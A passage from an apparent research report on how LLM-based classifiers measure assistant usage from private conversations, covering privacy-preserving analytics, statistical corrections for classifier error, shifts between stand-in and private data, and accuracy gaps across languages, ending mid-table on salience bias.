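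The phone encrypts a transcript and sends it with a list of the programs allowed to process it. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs. They run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot look into. There, the small open model Gemma 3 4B assigns each transcript a topic, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The system counts the topics, adds noise with ε = 1, and releases only the noisy totals. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

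Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as covering each user. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) say it covers each upload separately. The two guarantees are equivalent only if each user's phone uploads once.

Outsiders can inspect the published code and confirm that Google runs it, but this check covers privacy, not accuracy. The noise protects users whatever the model is asked, so the rules the phone checks do not include the model's instructions. An outsider can verify how much noise was added to the total for business meetings, but not how the instructions defined a business meeting.

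Google does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for the topic labels. Lagzdin and Ramage propose a way to check a related feature, the summaries that Recorder writes on the phone. A second model inside the secure hardware would rate real summaries, and only noisy totals of its ratings would leave. They prefer this to relying only on synthetic data, which may not represent real use. Tandon's June 2026 slides, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, still listed such automatic rating as future work. At that time, the system ran on ordinary processors, handled up to about 100,000 inputs at a time, and had trouble running larger models.

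One part of the system already measures private data this way. Before adding noise, the system must limit how much one upload can contribute to the totals, and a badly chosen limit makes the totals less accurate. Analysts used to set the limit using substitute data, but Cheu and colleagues point out that finding or generating data similar enough to the private data is difficult. The system now estimates the limit from a random part of the private data, under the same privacy guarantee.

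An accuracy check could work similarly. A larger model would label a random sample of transcripts inside the hardware, and the system would publish its rate of agreement with Gemma, with noise added. Unlike the tests on public or synthetic text, this would test the classifier on the private data, and nobody would have to read it. But any mistake the two models share would count as agreement. Google could look for such mistakes by having people check the larger model's labels on public transcripts, though it would have to assume that the model makes the same mistakes on private ones.

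## Whether error rates measured on stand-in data hold for the private data

Every test on synthetic or consented conversations depends on the assumption that the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on the private ones. A test showing that it catches 90% of the medical questions in WildChat, for example, is useful only if it also catches about 90% of those in the private conversations.

Error rates measured on stand-in data may not hold for the private data because private users raise different topics, for example more programming and less fiction. Researchers can correct for that with arithmetic. Private conversations may also differ from stand-in conversations on the same topic. People in WildChat might name their illness in the first line, while private users might mention it halfway through a complaint about work. Researchers can't correct for this difference until someone has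 labelled some of these conversations, because until then nobody knows how often the classifier misses them.

### Correcting for a different mix of topics

The share that a company publishes for a category includes the members that the classifier catches and the non-members that it wrongly adds:

observed share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

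prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for labels from language models.

Suppose 1% of private conversations are about disputes with a landlord, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It correctly labels 0.90 × 1% = 0.90% of all conversations and wrongly labels 0.02 × 99% = 1.98%. The company would publish 2.88%, almost three times the true share, and about 69% of the conversations behind that figure would have nothing to do with landlords. The correction recovers the truth:

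(0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 0.01

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect classifier's uncorrected shares are too high for rare categories and too low for common ones. With a false positive rate of 0.02 and a false negative rate of 0.10, the two kinds of mistake cancel at a prevalence of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%. If a company's classifier had the same error rates for every topic, its published totals would overstate minor uses of the assistant and understate major ones.

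The correction works for any mix of topics, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Precision and kappa change with the mix, as this comparison of one classifier on two sets of data shows:

| | Consented sample | Private conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 83% | 31% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.46 |

A kappa measured on WildChat doesn't apply to private messages, even if the classifier behaves identically on both. If a study publishes only a kappa, readers can't correct for this.

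With more than two categories, researchers need a confusion matrix. In this invented example, each column gives the labels that the classifier assigns to one true category:

| Classifier's label | Truly seeking information | Truly practical guidance | Truly something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Practical guidance | 15% | 90% | 5% |
| Something else | 5% | 5% | 90% |

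If the true shares are 30%, 25% and 45%, the classifier reports 0.80 × 30 + 0.05 × 25 + 0.05 × 45 = 27.5% for seeking information. The same calculation gives 29.25% for practical guidance, so the smaller category looks larger. A researcher who knows the matrix, K, can write one equation for each label and solve them together:

observed shares = K × true shares, so true shares = K⁻¹ × observed shares

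*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) used this method to count plankton in images from an underwater instrument. It took the classifier's error rates from 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and applied them to 329,832 images from 2014, in which plankton made up a different share. The corrected interval contained the true count, while the classifier's uncorrected count was wrong. The paper could confirm this because people had also labelled the 2014 images.

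The method needs enough labelled examples of every category. For OpenAI's 332 work activities, the matrix would have more than 110,000 cells, but OpenAI's annotators labelled 100 messages for that task.

The formula can also give a negative prevalence, which is impossible. This would happen if the landlord classifier labelled only 1.5% of conversations, less than the 2% or so it should label by mistake alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, sets negative results to zero. The model's specificity of 0.968 was estimated from 94 pairs, three of which it got wrong, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study acknowledges that it assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs it corrected.

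A very insensitive classifier causes a worse problem because it can flag nothing, and no formula can then recover the true rate. The LLM judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in an automated transaction agent, and it flagged nothing in one batch.

### How a small change in error rates affects the result

Suppose the landlord classifier's specificity is 97.5% on the private conversations, instead of the 98% measured on stand-in data. Perhaps private users ask more often about mortgages, which the classifier confuses with rent. It now reports 3.375%, and a company that still assumes 98% calculates

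(0.03375 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 1.56%

A difference of half a percentage point in specificity has made the corrected share more than 1.5 times the true share. If specificity were 98.5%, the same calculation would give 0.44%. Sensitivity matters much less here. A fall from 90% to 80% would lower the corrected share only from 1% to 0.89%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model estimates how many views go to content that breaks the site's rules. If such content accounts for 0.1% of views, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's detections wrong. The correction is much safer for common categories. At a true share of 35%, the half-point fall in the landlord classifier's specificity would move the corrected figure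 by only about 0.4 points.

Measuring specificity this precisely takes a large test. For a rare category, the margin of error around the corrected share is roughly

1.96 × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / *m*) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where *m* is the number of non-members in the test. With 149 messages, the size of OpenAI's test on WildChat, the margin for the landlord category would be about 2.6 percentage points, which is useless for a share of 1%. With the 19,476 conversations of Clio's synthetic test, it would be about 0.2 points. A company can therefore get precise error rates from invented users or rough ones from real users, unless it pays people to label thousands of consented conversations.

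Lee and colleagues conclude that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased when the test data and the target data differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that this holds only if the classifier's mistakes depend only on the true label, and shows a case where they don't. Two LLM judges marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the same biology questions. Fiedler measured each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. One judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other scored 0.18 and 0.53.

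Both models answered the same questions, so only the writer of the answers differed. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the weaker one look clearly better. A topic classifier should suffer less, because naming a topic is much easier than marking biology answers, and the correction magnifies mismatches most when the judge is poor. On mathematics questions, the differences were also small enough to be due to chance. But consented and private conversations also have different writers, as do any two groups of users that a company compares.

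### How public collections differ from private use

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a million Claude conversations from October 2024. Programming was common in all three, at 15–25% of conversations, but the other main uses differed. WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image generators, especially Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations testing what a model could or would do, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. On Claude, web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10% of conversations, and writing, research and education each made up 6–10%.

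Clio's own mistakes could account for some of these differences. However, anyone can read WildChat and confirm that it is full of Midjourney prompts.

Image prompts made up most of a broad WildChat category for digital content and marketing materials. If they had their own category, the confusion matrix could correct for a different share of them in the private data. Within a broad category, a different share can change the classifier's sensitivity. Suppose a classifier catches 98% of the image-prompt requests in such a category and 80% of everything else. If image prompts are 60% of the category in WildChat, the measured sensitivity is 0.91. If they are 5% of it in the private data, the true sensitivity is 0.81. Sensitivity for the whole category falls by ten percentage points, even though the classifier's sensitivity to each kind of request is the same in both datasets.

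Researchers can reduce this problem by scoring narrower categories separately, though each category then needs its own labelled examples. They can also give more weight to kinds of conversation that are rarer in the consented data than in private use, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in a version of their method. For example, if conversations of more than 20 messages are 5% of WildChat and 15% of private use, each long WildChat conversation counts three times. A company can count messages and languages without reading the conversations. But the weights help only if long conversations in WildChat resemble long private ones in other ways, and they can't help with a use that never appears in WildChat.

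Anthropic's 2026 pilot is still the best direct evidence that the assumption can fail, because some questions worked on WildChat but not on real Claude conversations. Claude answered the pilot's questions in its own words, and such answers probably go wrong more easily than labels from a fixed list. Anthropic reported no error rates, so the pilot doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

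### Filters, shortened conversations and new models

A classifier's error rate can change when it receives the same conversations in a different form. The filter that removes personal details in OpenAI's study can cause this, because names and places often reveal why someone is writing. "Remind Dana at Brightwell about the invoice" sounds like work, but without the two names it could be about a private debt. If a company tests its classifier on invented messages with the names left in, it will probably overestimate the classifier's accuracy on the filtered conversations.

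Having people label the filtered text doesn't solve this, because they may guess wrong in the same way as the classifier. It would be better for them to label consented conversations with the personal details left in, and for the company to run the classifier on the same conversations with and without the filter. The difference between the two scores would show how much the filter reduces accuracy, and nobody would need to read private text.

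OpenAI's limit of ten earlier messages has a similar effect. If the café owner spent 15 messages on the tone of the email, the classifier might not receive the one that mentions the café. Suppose it catches 90% of work messages when the context is complete and 70% when part of it is missing. If 5% of the test messages and 30% of the private ones have missing context, sensitivity is 89% in the test and 84% in private use. Reporting scores separately for short and long conversations would let a company correct for this.

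Error rates can also change after a test. Dobi and colleagues found that individual models differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of violations they caught, so Pinterest tests every new model against expert labels before using it. In the landlord example, switching to a model with a specificity of 97.5% instead of 98% would raise the published share from 2.88% to 3.38%. That would look like 17% growth in landlord disputes even though people's behaviour had not changed.

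A company can detect a jump like this by having the old and new models label the same month of private conversations. No one has to read the conversations, but the comparison can't show which model is right. It also can't detect a change in the conversations. If an assistant gains a new feature, such as image editing, people may start making requests that the original test never included, and the error rates can change even though the classifier hasn't.

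### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Statisticians have developed methods that avoid borrowing error rates from other data. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a model's labels for the whole dataset and human labels for a small random sample of it. If a label is 1 for members of a category and 0 for everything else, then

estimate = average model label in the whole dataset − average of (model label − human label) in the sample

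The first term is the published share, and the second is the amount by which the model over-counts. The earlier example is a simple case of this method: staff read 400 private messages and corrected a share of 40% to 35%, give or take 3.8 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.7 points, so the model's labels add about as much information as reading another 220 messages.

The gain is larger when the model is more accurate. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms required 189 human-labelled images with the method and 449 without it.

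*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that with a poor model, prediction-powered inference gains little precision but its confidence intervals remain valid. They are valid only if the model has not learned from the labelled sample. If researchers rewrite a classifier's instructions until it agrees with their 400 labels, they need a fresh labelled sample to measure its errors.

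The human labels must also come from the dataset that the estimate describes. Suppose a company takes them from the consented sample in the earlier table, where landlord disputes are 10% of conversations. The classifier reports 10.8% there, an over-count of 0.8 points. Subtracting 0.8 from the 2.88% reported for private conversations gives 2.08%, about twice the true share. Labelling more consented conversations would only make the company more confident in this wrong figure. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer here because sensitivity and specificity are the same in both datasets, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the confusion matrix to correct for a changed mix, but that requires the conversations within each category to be alike in both datasets.

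Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a related method called design-based supervised learning. It starts with a predicted label for every document. When a person has read a document, the method replaces the prediction with

prediction + (human label − prediction) / π

where π is the probability that the researchers would choose that document for reading. If they read 100 of 10,000 conversations at random, π is 0.01, so each correction counts 100 times to represent the conversations that nobody read. The probabilities can vary. Staff could read more of the conversations that a classifier has flagged, as long as they record the probabilities they used.

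The guarantee requires every document to have a known, nonzero probability, π, of being selected for labelling. If nobody may read private conversations, π is zero for all of them and the formula divides by zero. If only some users consent, π is above zero only for their conversations, and the result describes only those users. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used when documents from the target population are unavailable for labelling.

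Pinterest has access to its target data. Dobi and colleagues explain that human reviewers check a random part of each day's sample because error rates from a convenient test set may not match the error rates on content people view. The sampling favours content that another model scores as risky, which raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times. Pinterest then adjusts its estimates for this.

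### Errors in comparisons between groups

Classification errors can also lead researchers to find differences between groups that don't exist, or to miss real ones. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 90% of the model's labels were correct, but a regression that used them without adjusting for the errors produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models' labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions, using data from published social science. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. In most of these errors,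 the models' labels failed to show a real difference. Better models led to fewer wrong conclusions, and the models tested are now old, so the figure is probably lower today. Agreement between human labellers didn't predict which tasks had a low risk of wrong conclusions.

Using only 100 human labels kept false discoveries to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a correction produced 30–40%. Corrections such as the one by Egami and colleagues reduced false discoveries to the expected level, but the share of real differences that researchers missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

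When a company classifies a million messages, the sampling error around a share of 32.2% is only about 0.09 points, so a change of half a point from one month to the next looks certain. But if the classifier's error rates could also have moved by half a point, the company can't tell whether the share really changed. Correcting each month's total with a few hundred human labels would account for the classifier's errors, but the margin of error would grow to several points, too wide to detect small changes.

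### Checking only the flagged conversations

People often check a classifier by reading only what it has flagged, since most of the rest is irrelevant. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this method on ChatGPT histories donated by paid research participants. A model found 7,100 submissions in which ChatGPT had helped with the answers, and flagged 73 of them because the instructions had visibly banned AI. A person read all 73 and confirmed 61, a precision of 83.6%.

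Nobody knows how many bans the model missed among the other 7,027 submissions. If it missed none, its sensitivity was 100%. If 1% of them contained a ban, it missed about 70, and its sensitivity was about 47%. Even reading 300 of them and finding no bans would not rule this out. Sehgal and colleagues state that they can't estimate sensitivity from the flagged cases, and they don't use those cases to estimate how common banned use is. They report only that participants were paid for all 60 of the confirmed cases that had a payment decision.

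A company whose staff may read only flagged conversations has the same gap in its knowledge. But for a rare category, flagged conversations contain most of the information that the company needs. The classifier has already labelled the full dataset, so the company knows the observed share almost exactly. Correctly flagged conversations make up the same share of the data whether it calculates this as observed share × precision or as prevalence × sensitivity. Therefore

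prevalence = observed share × precision / sensitivity

In the landlord example, staff who read 400 flagged private conversations would find that about 31% deserve the label, give or take 4.5 points. Correctly flagged conversations would then be 0.9% of the total, give or take about 0.13 points. The company could take sensitivity from stand-in data, because a moderate error in it changes the prevalence estimate only slightly. A sensitivity anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95 gives a prevalence between about 0.95% and 1.13%, before allowing for sampling error. By comparison, a half-point error in specificity taken from stand-in data moved the estimate from 1% to 1.56%.

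This works only if sensitivity is reasonably high. If the classifier misses most of a category because private users express it in ways the test never included, examining the flagged conversations will not reveal the problem.

### Comparing all three kinds of data

The most direct way to test whether the error rates hold would be to score one classifier on synthetic conversations, a consented sample and an authorised sample of private conversations. The model, instructions, privacy filter and length limit would have to be the same each time. The same people should label the consented and private samples, because otherwise a difference between labellers could look like a difference in the classifier's accuracy. They should label them without seeing the classifier's answers, and should also check a sample of the synthetic conversations. The company could then publish a full confusion matrix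 for each kind of data.

If the private error rates matched those from the consented sample but not the synthetic one, companies would have good reason to trust tests on WildChat and to use synthetic tests mainly for comparing versions. If neither matched, published totals would need regular checks against private data. How well the rates match might also differ by category, since requests to fix code probably look much the same in every dataset, while requests for emotional support may not.

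No company appears to have published a comparison of a classifier's error rates on stand-in and private data. Tamkin and colleagues came closest, with a synthetic test of Clio and a review of real conversations. But the test found 94% accuracy for broad categories, while the review found 93% for summaries, so the two figures don't show whether error rates carry over.

Comparing a classifier's sensitivity on stand-in and private data would be practical only for common categories. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, researchers need about 700 true members of the category in each sample. Staff would have to read about 2,300 private conversations if the category makes up 30% of use, and about 70,000 if it makes up 1%. Companies will therefore probably have to keep estimating sensitivity for rare topics from stand-in data.

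## Whether the classifiers work equally well across languages

A classifier's error rates can also differ between groups of private users, and language is one of the most likely reasons. Companies use their totals to compare countries, so a classifier that makes more mistakes in one language than in another can make use appear to differ between countries when it doesn't.

Suppose English and Georgian speakers use an assistant in exactly the same way. In both languages, 5% of conversations are about health and 40% are about work, but the classifier is less accurate in Georgian:

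| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Published health share | Published work share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 99% | 5.7% | 38.6% |
| Georgian | 80% | 97% | 6.9% | 33.8% |

A reader would conclude that Georgians ask more about health and less about work. The company could correct the totals only if it knew the error rates for each language.

Some published findings depend on classifiers being equally accurate across languages. For example, Tamkin and colleagues reported that Japanese and Chinese conversations with Claude were more likely than others to discuss elder care. Yet many of the human checks on classifiers cover mainly English, including the checks on ShareChat's topic labels and on Hicke and Tomlinson's labels for task completion, and OpenAI's survey on emotional use.

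### Clio's scores in 15 languages

Tamkin and colleagues broke down Clio's accuracy on ordinary synthetic conversations by language, using 1,243 to 1,357 conversations per language. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. It was close to the English figure in Ukrainian and Spanish, and between 93.5% and 94.4% in the other 11 languages.

The standard error of the difference between English and Georgian is

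√(0.954 × 0.046 / 1,354 + 0.927 × 0.073 / 1,262) = 0.009

or about 0.9 percentage points. The gap of 2.7 points is three times as large, which would normally rule out chance. But English and Georgian are the highest and lowest of 15 scores. If Clio were equally accurate in every language, samples of this size would still typically put about 2.3 points between the best and the worst. The 15 scores as a group vary about as much as chance alone would make them vary. The test is therefore weak evidence that Clio does worse in Georgian, and good evidence that any gap on this kind of text is small.

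A 2.7-point gap in accuracy would usually distort comparisons between the languages very little. Suppose a topic accounts for 1% of use in both languages, and the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly over the 19 wrong categories. The published shares would be about 1.2% in English and 1.3% in Georgian. If a third of all mistakes went to that topic instead, the shares would be about 2.5% and 3.3%, and readers could easily mistake that gap for a real difference in use.

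The 15 languages include Armenian and Afrikaans, but not Urdu, Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba. The breakdown also leaves out the concerning conversations, on which Clio did worse overall.

### What the synthetic conversations leave out

Claude wrote the test conversations in every language, so the Georgian ones contain only the Georgian that Claude can write. Slang outside Claude's vocabulary won't appear in them, so the test can't show that Claude would misunderstand a user who wrote such slang.

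A model can also write good examples in a language whose real texts it classifies poorly. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 70B ten human examples to imitate, had it write more in 11 languages, and trained smaller models on its output. In languages such as Welsh and Telugu, the smaller models sorted requests by purpose much better than Llama did, by up to 40 percentage points. But adding more of Llama's examples soon stopped helping, because they were less varied and informative than human ones.

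Clio's test also used the same 20 subjects in every language, but what people ask chatbots about differs by country. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Shreyasi Roy Chowdhury and Kiran Garimella ran topic discovery separately for users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, and ways to earn money online were among the top five in both India and Pakistan. A question about making money from YouTube could belong under finance, marketing or careers, and a test without such questions can't show where Clio would put it.

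Many people also mix languages. A student in Delhi might write "yaar exam ka stress bahut hai, kya karun?" (roughly, "Friend, I'm so stressed about the exam, what should I do?"), which is Hindi in Latin letters with two English words. A model asked to write in Hindi will probably produce standard Hindi in its usual script. Mixed text also makes it harder to report accuracy by language, because software often misidentifies the language. For this reason, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recorded only whether a conversation was in English or, for Brazil, in Portuguese.

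### ChatGPT histories from four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people they recruited through a platform for paid online tasks. GPT-5-mini labelled each conversation as work, coursework or personal, and separately as asking, doing or expressing. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations blind, from a random draw of 50 per country minus a few ambiguous ones. The labeller read English and Hindi directly, and Urdu and Portuguese in English translation.

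| Country | κ for asking, doing or expressing | κ for work, coursework or personal | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.44 | 0.76 | 49 |
| India | 0.51 | 0.90 | 47 |
| Pakistan | 0.53 | 0.84 | 48 |
| Brazil | 0.72 | 0.79 | 50 |
| All four | 0.55 | 0.82 | 194 |

The model matched the human label for work, coursework or personal in 88% of conversations, ranging from 84% in Nigeria to 94% in India. The standard error of that ten-point gap is about 6.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 50 conversations per country, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 68%, but would probably miss a much smaller one.

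The countries are also poor substitutes for languages. Agreement was lowest in Nigeria, where people used the most English (96% of "doing" conversations and 85% of "expressing" ones). In Pakistan, the corresponding shares were 87% and 74%, so the 48 Pakistani conversations probably included about 6 to 13 that were not in English, far too few to measure accuracy in Urdu. The sample contains many more conversations in Portuguese, but the researcher read those in translation.

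The model made about 23 mistakes on the first task, and in 15 of them it labelled a personal conversation as work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain that personal questions are sometimes phrased in professional language. Even if every other mistake was a work conversation labelled as something else, the model still over-counted work by about three percentage points in this sample. The study's figure for work, about 21% of all conversations, is therefore probably too high, which strengthens its main conclusion that most use is personal.

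The model did worse on the second task because it overused the "expressing" label. By the end of the study period, it gave this label to roughly a fifth of conversations. That figure is a noisy upper bound, and correcting for the error rates in the sample would lower it to about 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the mistakes to conversations that combine a personal disclosure with a request. For example, one user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does.

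Language may also explain some of these mistakes. Word meanings in India and translation in Pakistan and Brazil were among the largest topics in conversations labelled "expressing", although people who ask for a definition or translation are making a request. A user who pastes in an Urdu sentence without instructions probably wants it translated, but the model may label the conversation "expressing" because the sentence looks like a statement. Among the Indian conversations about word meanings, 50% of those labelled "expressing" were in English, compared with 72% of those labelled "asking" or "doing", so the model chose "expressing" more often when the conversation was not in English. The model may make more mistakes in other languages, or users may write differently in them, but 194 human labels are too few to tell which.

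### How translation can hide errors

A person who reads a conversation in translation depends on the translator's interpretation. If the translation makes a sarcastic remark in Urdu sound sincere, and the classifier misses the sarcasm in the original, the classifier will agree with the human reader and the test will count their shared mistake as a correct label. This is especially likely if a language model made the translation, because it may misunderstand the same phrases as the classifier. A bad translation can also make a correct label look wrong. Brazil's κ of 0.72, the highest for asking, doing or expressing, is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works well in Portuguese.

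*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) shows that labels based on a translation can change when someone reads the original. The study looked for phrases in which an assistant praises, confirms or disputes a user's false statement. For languages other than English, one researcher first labelled English translations made by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two native speakers per language then checked the labels against the original text and changed some of them. For example, both German speakers rejected labels that treated words translated as "vivid" and "practical" as praise.

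The study also compared Gemini's own labels with those of the native speakers, on 200 lines of text per language:

| Language | κ, person and person | κ, person and model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yoruba | 0.89 | 0.67 |

People agreed with each other most in Yoruba, but this doesn't mean the task was easiest there. Outside English, both native speakers started from the same draft labels, which probably made them agree more. The drafts were based on Gemini's translations, so some of Gemini's misreadings may also have survived in the human labels. The fall in the model's κ from 0.78 in English to 0.67 in Yoruba may therefore understate the real gap.

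Researchers can measure how translation affects a classifier by having people label the original text, then having a model classify both the original and its translation. Milano, Plum and colleagues (2026), in *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society*, did this with Luxembourgish online comments about Luxembourg's languages. GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.558 on the originals to 0.596 on English translations, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.537 to 0.490. A company considering whether to translate every conversation before classifying it would need to test the effect on its own model. Translation can also remove useful information, such as how words were spelled. Milano and colleagues kept the commenters' original spelling because, in a language without a fully established standard, correct or incorrect spelling may itself express an attitude.

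### Translated sentences and native writing

Researchers can compare many languages on equal terms by translating the same text into all of them. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used sentences from English Wikipedia that professionals had translated into about 200 languages. People had sorted the English sentences into seven topics, and each translation kept the label of its original. Every language therefore has the same 204 test sentences, so the subjects are no harder in one language than in another.

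The gaps on this test are much larger than Clio's. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of three models averaged 88.2% on the languages of western, northern and southern Europe and 74.9% on African languages. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, scored 85.1% and 59.9%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones probably do better, but Clio ran on models from the same period.

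Translated sentences still don't closely resemble what people write to an assistant. Yu, Alabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *INJONGO* that translations tend to sound unnatural and keep subjects from the original culture. Instead of translating sentences, they gave native speakers of 16 African languages an English request and asked them to write similar requests of their own. A Xhosa speaker given a request to send ten dollars from Bank of America to Capital One wrote about moving 200 rand between two South African banks.

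GPT-4o sorted these requests into 40 categories. It was right on 80.9% of the English requests and on an average of 65.1% of those in African languages. Accuracy varied widely among the African languages. It was 84.5% in Swahili, higher than in English, but 15.1% in Ewe, which has about seven million speakers.

When each language has its own test, a model may score lower in one language because that test's requests are harder to classify. Yu and colleagues also trained a small model on labelled examples from each language, which helps check this. The small model reached 90.4% in Ewe, so the Ewe requests contained enough information to classify them, and GPT-4o failed because it did not know Ewe well enough. Adding five examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro's instructions raised its average accuracy across languages by 14.3 points.

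Newer large models have narrower gaps between languages. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, from 2025, identified the purpose of 87.8% of requests in English and 84.4% across 14 African languages, which did not include Ewe. But Gemma 3 27B's accuracy still dropped from 79.6% in English to 55.2% in the African languages. Model size matters because companies often use small models to label large numbers of conversations cheaply. Google's system for Recorder, for example, uses Gemma 3 4B, which is much smaller than the version tested.

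Even some recent models perform poorly in languages with little available text. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of open models, including Gemma 4. The best scored almost 99% in the languages with the most text, but all of them scored 60–69% in those with the least, where random guessing would score 50%. The study tested linguistic ability rather than labelling. Topic labels should suffer less than judgments of tone or purpose, because a model can often infer a conversation's topic from a few familiar words.

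A classifier's scores can also differ between languages because different people labeled the data it is judged against. In *Universal NER v2* (2026), models marked the names of people, places and organisations in text from many languages. They agreed well with human annotators on a Greek dataset and poorly on a Czech one, and the paper notes that the score depends partly on who the annotators were. If one person labels the Urdu conversations and another the Portuguese ones, the classifier could look worse in one language because its labeler was stricter. This problem would be smaller if two native speakers of each language labeled the conversations independently, after discussing the same practice examples with the other language teams.

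### Changing only the language

Researchers can also give a model the same text in different languages and check whether its answer changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five LLM judges and 25 languages. The judges evaluated answers to various tasks. All the answers were correct, so a perfect judge would have labeled every one correct in every language. Consistency across languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, and was especially low in languages with little training data.

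That average makes the judges look less consistent than they were, because kappa is often low when nearly every label is the same. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers to one set of questions and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that it gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had a higher kappa, 0.54, on a set of summaries, but it approved 65.6% of them, and these figures imply the same verdict about 79% of the time. The share of labels that change with the language would be easier to interpret than kappa.

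Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested a judge on six datasets, each with the same items in several languages. The judge was most consistent on one dataset, with a κ of 0.55, but was right on only 56% of its items. A topic classifier could label every question about a religious fast as dieting, in all languages, and still get a perfect score on a consistency test.

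Few researchers check LLM judges outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned such judges. Only 33 of them used judges in multilingual or low-resource settings, and most relied on a single model. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) notes that researchers turn to models in the first place because human labels are expensive to collect in many languages. Detecting a five-point fall in accuracy takes about 700 labelled conversations per language, so the 15 languages in Clio's test would require more than 10,000.

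A company could use a consistency test to decide which languages most need human readers, without anyone reading private conversations. A model would translate a sample of Georgian conversations into English, and the classifier would label both versions. Suppose 12% of the labels change. If the translations are accurate, two different labels can't both be right, so the classifier must be wrong on at least 6% of the conversations in one of the two versions. Bad translations would cause some of the changes, though, and the test would miss mistakes that occur in both versions. But if only 3% of labels changed in Spanish, the company would have a good reason to hire Georgian readers first and have them label conversations that users had agreed to share.

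## Whether classifiers over-count striking topics

Salience bias is a tendency to label a conversation by its most striking part instead of its main part. A classifier with this bias would label the café owner's conversation "health" because of one question about a sleeping pill, although eight messages were about a letter to the landlord. If this happens often, companies overstate how common the medical, emotional and dangerous uses of their assistants are, and these uses also attract the most public attention.

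Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are mainly about health, and another 100 contain a side question about health. The classifier labels all 50 correctly, but it also labels 30 of the 100 as health.

| | Labelled health | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly about health | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Side question about health | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No question about health | 0 | 850 | 850 |
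| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

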